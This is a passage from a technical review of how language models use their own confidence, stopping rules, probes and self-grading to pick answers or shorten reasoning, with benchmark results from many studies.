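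Untrained models often give high scores to wrong answers, so the method trains them to score better, without an answer key:

1. The model writes several responses to each training question and scores each one.
2. A program groups the responses by final answer and computes each answer's share of the total score.
3. Training moves the model's score for each response towards its answer's share. It also teaches the model to reproduce the responses with high shares.
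4. At test time, each response's vote counts in proportion to its score.

In the divisor example, suppose the two responses that answer 24 score 0.9 and 0.7, the one that answers 6 scores 0.8, and the one that answers 22 scores 0.6. The answer 24 then has 1.6 of the total score of 3.0, or 53%, and the answer 6 has 27%. Training would pull the score for 6 down from 0.8 towards 0.27. But if most responses share a mistake, this training would reinforce it, as would training a model to agree with its own majority vote.

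On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, a plain vote over 16 responses from the trained Llama 3.1 8B was right 81.0% of the time, and the weighted vote 83.6%. To reach 85.0%, the weighted vote needed 94.2% fewer responses than the plain vote. Huang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and these results come from the pairing where weighting raised accuracy most, by 2.6 points. In the other eight pairings, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The reduction in responses is so large partly because voting accuracy levels off, so even a small further improvement takes many more votes.

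The calibration training also contributed little to this gain. Huang and colleagues already got 83.4% accuracy when they weighted the same responses by scores from the model without that training.

One reason may be that calibration is different from ranking. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A model that gave every response the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter imitation of R1 on MathQA, training cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 13.2 points to 4.3, but the chance that a right response outscored a wrong one fell from 79% to 66%.

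### Using confidence to guide a search

The methods described so far need complete responses. *Guided by Gut* (Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, ACL 2026) uses confidence to decide which unfinished traces to continue. The confidence of a reasoning step, usually a sentence or short paragraph, is the exponential of the average log-probability of its tokens. For a step of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.71.

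In the standard setting, the search grows 16 traces. At each point the model writes two possible next steps for every trace. A program scores each step by its confidence plus half its novelty, where novelty is the share of its tokens that have not yet appeared in the trace, and keeps the higher-scoring step. A vote weighted by confidence then chooses among the completed traces' answers. Ghasemabadi and colleagues count this as 32 paths and compare it with a plain vote over 32 complete responses.

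Before the search, they train the model on 817 mathematics problems with known answers. With C as the confidence over the last steps of a response, the reward is

- 1 + C⁴ if the answer is right
- 1 − 10 × C⁴ if the answer is wrong

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of 1.66, and a wrong one earns −5.56. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer earns 1.06 and a wrong one 0.38. Training therefore mainly discourages confident mistakes. The method needs no verifier when the model answers a question, but training requires an answer key.

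In the main results on AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the search scored 66.7%, the same as a 32-billion-parameter model that answers once. The 66.7% was the best of four runs, which averaged 58.9%, while a plain vote over 32 responses averaged 52.2%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the search averaged 71.7% and the vote 72.2%. The search had a clearer advantage in memory, needing about half as much as the vote to store its traces.

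Most of the small model's gain over voting came from the training. The search averaged 54.5% without training and 54.9% after training that rewarded only correctness. The same pattern appeared on LiveCodeBench, where a single attempt scored 16.9%, and a two-branch search scored 16.5% before training and 20.1% after. The comparison doesn't include a score for the trained model answering once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better selection.

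### Confidence on hard problems

Kong and colleagues found that confidence is an unreliable sign of correctness on hard problems. Across all of LiveCodeBench, correct programs from GPT-OSS-120B had higher average confidence than incorrect ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, incorrect programs had the higher average, at 9.03 compared with 8.79 for correct ones.

The reversal is slight. On these problems, a correct program had higher confidence than an incorrect one 47% of the time, and for Qwen3-Next-80B it was 50%. Average confidence is therefore nearly uninformative. Extreme scores reduce accuracy more, because the rule returns only the highest-scoring candidate, and the incorrect programs had a long tail of very high scores. If, for example, 2% of incorrect programs score higher than any correct one, the chance that at least one candidate has such a score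 is 13% when seven of eight candidates are incorrect, and 68% when 56 of 64 are. Adding candidates can therefore make the choice worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rule's accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose at first and then fell sharply as Kong and colleagues added candidates.

The problem does not affect every model. For a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1, choosing the program with the highest confidence out of 64 raised accuracy from 47.8% to 54.9%.

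Kong and colleagues' remedy, which they call consilience, compares the end of the reasoning trace with its beginning:

score = final confidence − α × initial confidence

Consilience skips the first 5% of each trace because all candidates begin similarly. Initial confidence is the average over the next 20%, and final confidence is the average over the last 20%. The score is final confidence minus α times initial confidence, with α set to 3. If one trace starts at 12 and ends at 14, and another starts at 9 and ends at 12, average confidence favours the first. Their consilience scores are 14 − 36 = −22 and 12 − 27 = −15, so consilience selects the second.

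When GPT-OSS-120B wrote 64 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, choosing among them by this score gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a single attempt. Choosing by average confidence gave 64.5%, and scoring only the last fifth of the response, a variant of a method called DeepConf, gave 61.9%. Other results were mixed. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 80.2% to 81.1% on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 52.6% to 52.0% on HMMT.

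Most of the benefit came on problems of medium difficulty. Kong and colleagues split LiveCodeBench into thirds by how often GPT-OSS-120B solved each problem. In the middle third, consilience returned a correct program 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for average confidence. In the hardest third, the rates were only 17.2% and 13.4%.

### Testing the explanation

Kong and colleagues attribute the failure on hard problems to early commitment. Early confidence is high when the model's probabilities are concentrated on one approach from the start rather than spread over several, and the model may then never revise a mistaken assumption.

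Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about finding a tree's longest downward path in which no value repeats. Only four of 128 attempts by Qwen3-Next-80B were correct. The response with the highest average confidence started from the assumption that the search must stop whenever a value repeats, and its program missed valid paths further down. The first 2,048 tokens of the response chosen by consilience were about where a valid path could begin, and that response found the right rule. The example illustrates early commitment, but Kong and colleagues picked it themselves, so it isn't evidence of how common early commitment is.

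In a more informative statistical test, confidence on hard LiveCodeBench problems rose more from beginning to end in correct responses than in incorrect ones, for both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The evidence was borderline on GPQA, and HMMT had only seven hard problems, too few to draw a conclusion.

Other work is consistent with this. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports substantially more logical flaws in traces where confidence is high early on than in traces where it builds gradually. It also describes a training method that counters early confidence and improves accuracy on hard problems in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training against early confidence is closer to a causal test than comparing finished traces is, although training can change other things too. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*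 (2026) uses the rise in confidence along each trace to weight votes.

Length could also explain part of this pattern. Reasoning models' correct responses tend to be shorter than their incorrect ones to the same question, and consilience measures confidence over fixed percentages of each trace. The initial window ends at token 1,250 in a 5,000-token trace but at token 12,500 in a 50,000-token trace, when the model may be doing a different kind of work. Kong and colleagues also tried windows of 2,048 tokens, which still raised GPT-OSS-120B's score to 67.8%, so the percentages alone do not produce the effect. But they did not compare correct and incorrect traces of equal length, or test consilience against a rule that returns the shortest trace. Without those comparisons, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from early exploration.

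The result also depends on which text the score covers. Scoring the reasoning alone gave the 69.7% accuracy. When Kong and colleagues included the final program, accuracy fell to 62.2%, below that of a single attempt. They argue that a final answer mostly restates earlier conclusions, so high confidence in it is weak evidence about the reasoning. This explanation is plausible for GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly better with the program included. Kong and colleagues note that this model often continues its reasoning in code comments.

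### Code, proofs and essays

Confidence matters most where a plain vote is impossible, as with most code, proofs and essays. Researchers have tested it mainly on code, because test suites can grade the chosen program afterwards. Kong and colleagues also tried consilience on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that each take a model many steps. Whenever the model was about to make a large edit, it wrote 32 versions and consilience chose one. The share of problems solved rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Running time for Qwen3-Coder-Next grew from 8 hours to 18.

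None of these experiments covers proofs or essays. A mathematics benchmark with numerical answers is a poor substitute for a test of proofs, because it counts a correct number as a success even when the reasoning is wrong. Kim and Kim cite several earlier studies in which models reached correct answers that did not follow from their written steps. Guessing can also produce correct answers, and on a multiple-choice test with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A lucky guess does no harm to someone who needs only the answer, but a faulty step makes a proof invalid. Essays are also hard to grade, because two good ones can reach opposite conclusions and there may be no answer key.

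Researchers also use known answers to choose these methods' settings. Kang and colleagues found that the best value of p rose from 0.5 with eight responses to 1.2 with 64. Kong and colleagues recommend choosing α and the window sizes for each model on a small set of solved problems. They set their own on LiveCodeBench, and the same settings raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on HMMT from 75.9% to 78.1%. This is some evidence that settings carry over from code to mathematics, but answers in both fields are easy to check. For essays, an operator would have to borrow settings from other tasks and couldn't measure whether they still worked.

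## Experiments on stopping early and shortening the reasoning

Most of the confidence methods described so far don't shorten what the model writes, because they need every candidate to be finished. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per question, and some of that text only re-checks an answer that is already right. Several groups have tried to use the model's own signals to remove this text. It is hard to remove the needless checks while keeping those that would catch a mistake.

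### Cutting off weak traces

DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced, saves tokens during a vote over many traces. It uses the same confidence score for each token as Kong and colleagues, but averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. An average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. For each question, DeepConf works as follows:

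1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces, and a program scores each by its least confident window.
2. The program sets a threshold from these scores. In the strict version, only the top 10% of the warm-up traces would pass. In the lenient version, 90% would.
3. The model writes more traces. If the confidence of the current window falls below the threshold, the program cuts the trace off and discards it.
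4. The remaining traces vote, each weighted by its confidence. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight or the number of traces reaches a limit, which was 512 in the main tests.

On AIME 2025, the strict version scored 97.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and used 84.7% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 traces, which scored 97.1%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is about a quarter of a problem. The paper's abstract also reports 99.9%, from a separate test that saved no tokens because the model finished all 512 traces. Only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings were counted in that vote.

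Results for other models varied. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces rose from 82.3% to 86.4% on AIME 2025 with 69% fewer tokens, while Qwen3-8B lost 4.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

Much of the saving comes from stopping once most answers agree, which has little to do with confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces in the strict version reduced this to 140 million, and ending the sampling at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million. In the lenient version, the figures were 194 million and 88 million. A plain vote could also stop early this way, but the comparison is with one that always uses all 512 traces.

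### Stopping when the answer stays the same

Other methods stop a single trace early. At intervals, a program copies the unfinished trace and makes the model give its current answer, here called a trial answer. The simplest rule is to stop when the last few trial answers agree.

Unlike the independent attempts in a majority vote, trial answers from one trace share most of their reasoning, so an early mistake can affect all of them. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 versions of the rule on saved traces from two models and three sets of competition mathematics problems. They set three standards before the test. The strictest required using at least 10% fewer tokens, counting those spent on trial answers, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. The other two allowed larger accuracy losses but required larger token savings. None of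 the 3,520 versions met any of the three standards.

One rule stopped the reasoning after 12 matching trial answers and saved 32% of tokens. In 216 cases, about one in nine of its stops, it returned an answer that the full trace later abandoned. The full trace replaced a wrong answer with the right one in 155 of these cases. In 16 others, stopping kept a right answer that the full trace lost, and in the remaining 45 both answers were wrong.

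Mo and colleagues argue that a model asked for its answer before it has worked one out will often give a placeholder. To test this, they asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same point in a trace. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third.

DEER, an earlier method, uses confidence instead of agreement. At boundaries between reasoning steps, the model writes a trial answer, and the program stops the trace if the average probability of the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. DEER met all three standards. Under the strictest, it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points. The saving depends on both the confidence signal and the boundaries where it is checked. Within the one-point limit, agreement rules applied at DEER's boundaries saved at most 3.9% of tokens, and confidence checked at the agreement rules'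 original points saved at most 13.9%. Neither combination met any of the three standards.

Other tests of confidence were less favourable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) checked the trial answer at the first point where each kind of rule would stop, across five models and five benchmarks. The answer was wrong 44% of the time for a DEER-style rule and 64% of the time for a rule that requires three matching answers. Full reasoning would also have failed on some of these questions, so these figures do not measure the accuracy lost by stopping early. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) measured that loss on four sets of difficult mathematics problems, where stopping at one confident trial answer gave 44% accuracy and full reasoning gave 55%.

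The choice of threshold may explain part of the disagreement. Mo and colleagues chose among 14 thresholds using solved problems of the same kind as their test problems. According to *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), DEER's accuracy and savings depend heavily on the threshold and vary considerably between tasks.

### Reading the model's internal state

A stopping rule can avoid the cost of trial answers by reading the numbers that the model computes internally at each token, known as its hidden state. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict from these numbers whether an intermediate answer is right. In the simplest form, with hidden state h, learned weights w and a learned constant b,

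probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on six reasoning models, using up to 1,000 problems from each training set. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a new line of reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then found the intermediate answer in each part and labelled it right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. The probe depends on these labels for training but needs no answer key once it is in use.

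On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 reached 88.6% accuracy with full reasoning. Stopping at the first intermediate answer to which the probe gave more than a 0.9 probability of being correct kept the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A rule that always stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers reached only about 82.5%, while the probe reached 87.4% with the same number of tokens, so the probe's benefit did not come only from cutting traces that are too long.

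The same study found that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right before the model writes it, with accuracy rising to 79% as the answer approaches. Always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate, since about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right. A better measure is how often the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong one, which was 84% when it was trained and tested on MATH.

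The probe trained on MATH transferred unevenly to other tasks. It worked equally well on the easier GSM8K problems. On AIME it still ranked right answers above wrong ones 76% of the time, but it was poorly calibrated, with predicted probabilities an average of 28 points away from the actual success rate, compared with 3 on MATH. On a set of logic puzzles, it ranked answers correctly only 63% of the time, although a probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 67%.

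*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports larger savings on multiple-choice questions, where its probes predict which option is correct. With these probes, the model kept 97% of its original performance while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 50% fewer on the harder GPQA. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a larger network to find the stopping point and got its best results on tasks like those in its training data. It found no clear stopping point on very hard problems, where reasoning after the first answer may be needed to correct that answer.

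### Ten stopping methods on the same traces

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on five open models and counted the tokens used for trial answers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics and science benchmarks for three of the models. R1-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen model trained on R1's traces.

| Method | Signal for stopping | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
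|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | None | 82.4 | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty of written tokens | 82.4 | 84.1 | 76.6 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 77.3 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement of trial answers | 74.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Thought Calibration | Trained probe | 66.1 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| TERMINATOR | Larger trained network | 45.0 | 63.3 | 28.6 |
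| No reasoning trace | None | 38.1 | 51.3 | 26.9 |

Statistical Early Exit preserved accuracy but saved few tokens. DEER lost 3 to 12 points across the five models, far more than in the tests by Mo and colleagues. The audit used newer models and added science questions, so settings that suit competition mathematics may not carry over. The two trained methods learned only from mathematics problems. On R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR did little better than omitting the trace.

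Confidence in a trial answer is especially hard to use for code. The first 20 tokens of a program are mostly imports and function headings, which are easy to predict whichever algorithm follows.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the score of an ideal rule that tries 12 trace lengths and uses the answer key to choose the shortest one that gives a right answer. With this rule, GPT-OSS-20B would score 89.4%, seven points more than with full reasoning. This overstates what better stopping could gain, because 12 tries also give 12 chances to guess correctly. But some of the gain may be real, because when they stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each, right answers turned into wrong ones more often than sampling noise would explain. Stopping early can therefore preserve a right answer, although in the data from Mo and colleagues it far more often prevented a correction.

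### Leaving out the trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, removed the reasoning trace completely. They filled the section reserved for it with a sentence declaring that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its worked solution. This method, NoThinking, still produces written steps but leaves out the long search that normally comes before them. The main tests used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1.

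The strongest results come from formal proofs, where Lean checked every attempt. On the MiniF2F benchmark, one attempt with full reasoning proved 34.8% of the statements. Several attempts without a reasoning trace proved 36.4% and used 3.9 times fewer tokens in total. On ProofNet, the figures were 5.5% and 6.9%, with 4.1 times fewer tokens. Because Lean identifies any valid proof, only one attempt has to succeed.

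Much of the advantage disappears without a checker. In the next table, Ma and colleagues limit the length of each attempt, and a plain vote picks an answer from the same attempts used for the "some attempt is right" columns.

| Benchmark and token limit | Some attempt is right: with trace | Some attempt is right: no trace | Vote is right: with trace | Vote is right: no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
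| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

On AIME 2025, leaving out the trace raised the chance of producing a right answer by almost 14 points, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, or one problem. The limits also put ordinary reasoning at a disadvantage, because they cut off many traces before the end.

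Comparisons with uncut traces are harder to interpret. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, a confidence-weighted vote over attempts without a trace (NoThinking) scored 55.8%, and a single full trace scored 54.1%. The vote had one-ninth the latency, but latency here is the length of the longest parallel attempt, not the total computation. Voting also helped, since the same vote over ordinary traces limited to 3,000 tokens scored 58.5%. NoThinking was less effective on LiveCodeBench, where a plain vote is impossible and the researchers had to return the program in which the model was most confident.

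### Training a model to re-check less

In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of adding a stopping rule. They showed it about 340,000 solutions labelled right or wrong and trained it to reply with one of two fixed sentences, one confirming that every step was correct and the other warning of possible mistakes. The training included no examples of short reasoning. They expected a model that can recognise correct solutions to recheck them less.

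A 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 shortened its average trace on MATH-500 from 3,791 tokens to 2,125, and its accuracy changed from 94.0% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, trace length fell by 28% and accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8%. Training the same model to imitate short traces reduced length slightly more, but lowered its AIME 2025 accuracy to 32.1%.

Two further tests support the explanation. Chen and colleagues replaced the two replies with the words "North" and "South", and the traces still got shorter, so the meaning of the replies did not matter. When they assigned the replies at random, the traces did not get shorter. The shortening therefore depended on the model learning a difference between right and wrong solutions.

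Second, they took the beginnings of 50 correct solutions, each ending just before the model first wrote "Wait", and measured the probability of that word coming next. Both VeriThinker and training on short traces made it much less likely. They then inserted a mistake, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27. The VeriThinker model was now about as likely to write "Wait" as the original model. The model trained on short traces remained much less likely to do so, which means the training had suppressed re-checking even where it was needed.

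### Mistakes that later text would have repaired

The loss from shortening a trace depends on how often the model corrects its own mistakes later in it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make such corrections by inserting errors into their reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The first model continued as though it had written the altered text itself, without being asked to check it.

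| Model | GSM8K: no error | GSM8K: error inserted | MATH-500: no error | MATH-500: error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

R1 recovered almost completely, and even Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, recovered in many cases. The smallest models usually carried the error through to the answer. All these models are now nearly two years old or older.

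A correct final answer does not prove that the model noticed the error, because the model may have ignored the altered line and solved the problem afresh. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguished these outcomes in a similar test and found that models corrected the inserted error in 27% of continuations. Inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A model gave its own mistake a reasonable probability when generating it, but may give an outside edit a low one.

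The 155 lost corrections that Mo and colleagues counted involved natural mistakes, so they are better evidence of the harm from stopping early. Stopping early mostly does harm when the model would have found its error by continuing, such as a slip in arithmetic or a first guess that fails a later test. If the model never questions a misconception, it reaches the same wrong answer at any length, so cutting the trace loses no correction.

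### What a reader can no longer inspect

Shorter reasoning also leaves less evidence for anyone checking an answer or using the trace to monitor the model for safety. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the full response to one AIME problem about logarithms was 6,099 tokens long and included a guess that the model tested and rejected. The response without a trace was 373 tokens long. A reader can still check its steps but cannot see which alternatives the model considered. This matters less for a formal proof, because Lean checks the proof without using the trace.

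When a model stops reasoning early, its reasoning may not yet justify its answer. Nguyen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate how well the shortened reasoning supported each answer, and it rated the support for some correct answers as weaker than after full reasoning. They also found signs that models sometimes keep reasoning in the final answer after being forced to stop, though they detected this mainly by searching for words such as "wait" and "hmm", which is a rough measure.

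The decision to stop can be hard to inspect. A reader can see whether trial answers agree, but a probe's score is computed from thousands of internal numbers with no obvious meaning. With DeepConf, the difficulty is that the traces it cuts off never reach an answer. A figure of 95% agreement from the strict version covers only the traces that stayed above the threshold, so a reader cannot tell how many of the discarded ones would have disagreed.

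## Experiments in which a model grades its own answers

Votes, confidence scores and most stopping rules use signals that a model produces while it answers. In self-verification, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is right. Researchers expected this to help because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Checking that two large primes multiply to a given number is much easier than finding them from that number. Experiments between 2023 and 2025 gave conflicting results on whether language models benefit from this difference.

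### The dispute over self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested how well models revise their answers without outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again using the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy with each of three differently worded review prompts.

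The revision formula from Yang and colleagues explains why revision can easily lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. Since 95.5% of GPT-4's first answers were right, revision could help only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

Some earlier studies had reported gains because their programs used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. Huang and colleagues reproduced this effect with GPT-3.5, which reached 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the key. Using the key prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question it also lets the model rule out wrong options.

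Other reported gains came from weak comparisons. In one debate method, three copies of GPT-3.5 read and responded to one another's answers. With nine responses in total, this method scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Another study asked models to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but made clear only in the later feedback that all of them were required. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

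Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles whose answers a simple program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must write a plan to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with unrelated words for the actions.

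GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound checker judged the solutions instead. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback and simply started the problem over until the checker accepted a solution. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each version.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker says right or wrong | Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound checker | Vote over 15 |
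|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Mistaken rejections caused much of the drop in accuracy. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. When the model rejects correct answers this often, a self-critique loop usually continues past a correct answer and can end on a wrong one. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones, and self-critique raised accuracy by 15 points. Self-critique can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the model judges that kind of task.

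Stechly and colleagues argue that the content of the criticism matters little, because fresh attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts with it. But in Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the sound checker also named the first faulty step.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) got much better results by using self-checking to choose among many candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidates per question and graded each one up to 50 times. Each time, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched this version for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. A candidate's score was its share of favourable verdicts. If the top three candidates scored within five percentage points of one another and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

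| Benchmark | Problems | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Choice by self-grading | Some attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second paper | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

These figures come from single runs, and the AIME gain over voting is only four problems. On one of those problems, 124 of 200 candidates gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Grading chose 601, which scored 98%, while the answer 1 scored 36% and the best-scoring wrong answer scored 76%. Voting over more candidates could not have produced this choice, and on AIME as a whole, voting over 10,000 candidates was no more accurate than voting over 50.

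Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure generates about 130 million tokens per question, costing about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten gradings reduced the cost to about $200.

### Why the results differ

One mistaken criticism can lead a model to revise a right answer into a wrong one. If the model instead grades several candidates and selects among them, a right candidate stays available after a mistaken verdict, and later verdicts can outweigh it. If a right candidate passes 60% of its gradings and a wrong one passes 40%, the right candidate scores higher only 36% of the time after one grading each, and the two tie 48% of the time. After 50 gradings each, the right candidate scores higher about 97% of the time. Repeated grading helps here only because the right candidate is more likely to pass. It adds much less with a judge like GPT-4 on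 graph colouring, which rejects almost everything.

Asking Gemini to rewrite each solution before judging it reduced its grading errors slightly, and having it compare close candidates helped more. Without the comparisons, self-grading solved 457 problems on MATH, fewer than the 460 solved by voting, so the whole gain over voting on that benchmark came from the comparisons.

Models had also changed by 2025. Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong solutions from the difficult cases left over from their experiments and asked other models to judge them one at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 22.5% of the wrong solutions, GPT-4o 31.0%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 68.8%. The difference is large, although the scores understate how well the models judge ordinary solutions because the researchers picked these cases by hand.

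No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The findings are compatible, however, because Huang and colleagues show that a single round of unaided criticism is a poor basis for changing an answer, which doesn't rule out using many verdicts to choose among answers.

### Grading one answer at a time

Single grading takes the least computation when the model answers a yes-or-no question and the score is the probability of "Yes", as in self-calibration. *PRISM* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. It grades drafts partway through, drops the weak ones and explores variations of the rest. This was as accurate as finishing every draft and used substantially less computation, although the paper's main measure of computation leaves out the grading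 calls.

Self-grading can also use information that the answer's probabilities don't capture. *Score × Decoder* (2026) compared several ways to rank candidates and found that self-verification was best on nearly every measure. On one of the two models, however, it performed almost the same as a score based on the candidate's probability when judged by whether a top-ranked candidate was right.

The main weakness of grading answers separately is that many receive the same high mark. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding problem with 16 candidate programs, four of them correct. A small Qwen model gave 12 programs the maximum mark of 10, and the program it returned was too slow to pass the tests. The prompt contained no information about how good the other programs were, so the model had no common scale.

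One remedy is to replace the overall score with specific checks. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this to questions that require searching the web. The model breaks a question into requirements, looks for evidence on each, and labels each requirement supported, contradicted or not found. An answer's score is the share of requirements that are supported. With four candidate answers per question, this raised GPT-5 mini's average accuracy from 59.2% to 67.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. Asking the same models for one overall confidence score gave 64.7% and 75.2%.

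Two features of this experiment limit the comparison with mathematics. First, the model retrieved documents while checking, so its verdicts drew on outside information as well as its own judgement. Second, the researchers used the method to find errors in one benchmark's answer key and corrected them before reporting the main results, though they also tested a separate, uncorrected set of questions.

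### Comparing answers in pairs

When a model reads two answers together, it can use their differences to decide where to look for errors. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and 128 form 8,128. Singh and colleagues designed V1-Infer to rank candidates with far fewer comparisons than checking every pair would take.

In each comparison, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and a larger difference gives the result more weight:

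weight = difference between the two ratings ÷ 9, or a small minimum if that is larger

A candidate's score is its weighted win rate:

score = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a candidate beats one opponent 9 to 2 and loses to another 6 to 7. The weights are 7/9 and 1/9, so its score is 0.875. An unweighted win rate would be 0.5, because it counts the narrow loss as much as the clear win.

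V1-Infer starts by comparing random pairs of candidates and adds comparisons until every candidate has had a minimum number. It then pairs candidates as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. After each round, a program sorts them by score and pairs neighbours, preferably ones not yet compared. This concentrates comparisons on candidates whose order is uncertain. The experiments used one to three times as many comparisons as candidates, so at most 48 for 16 candidates.

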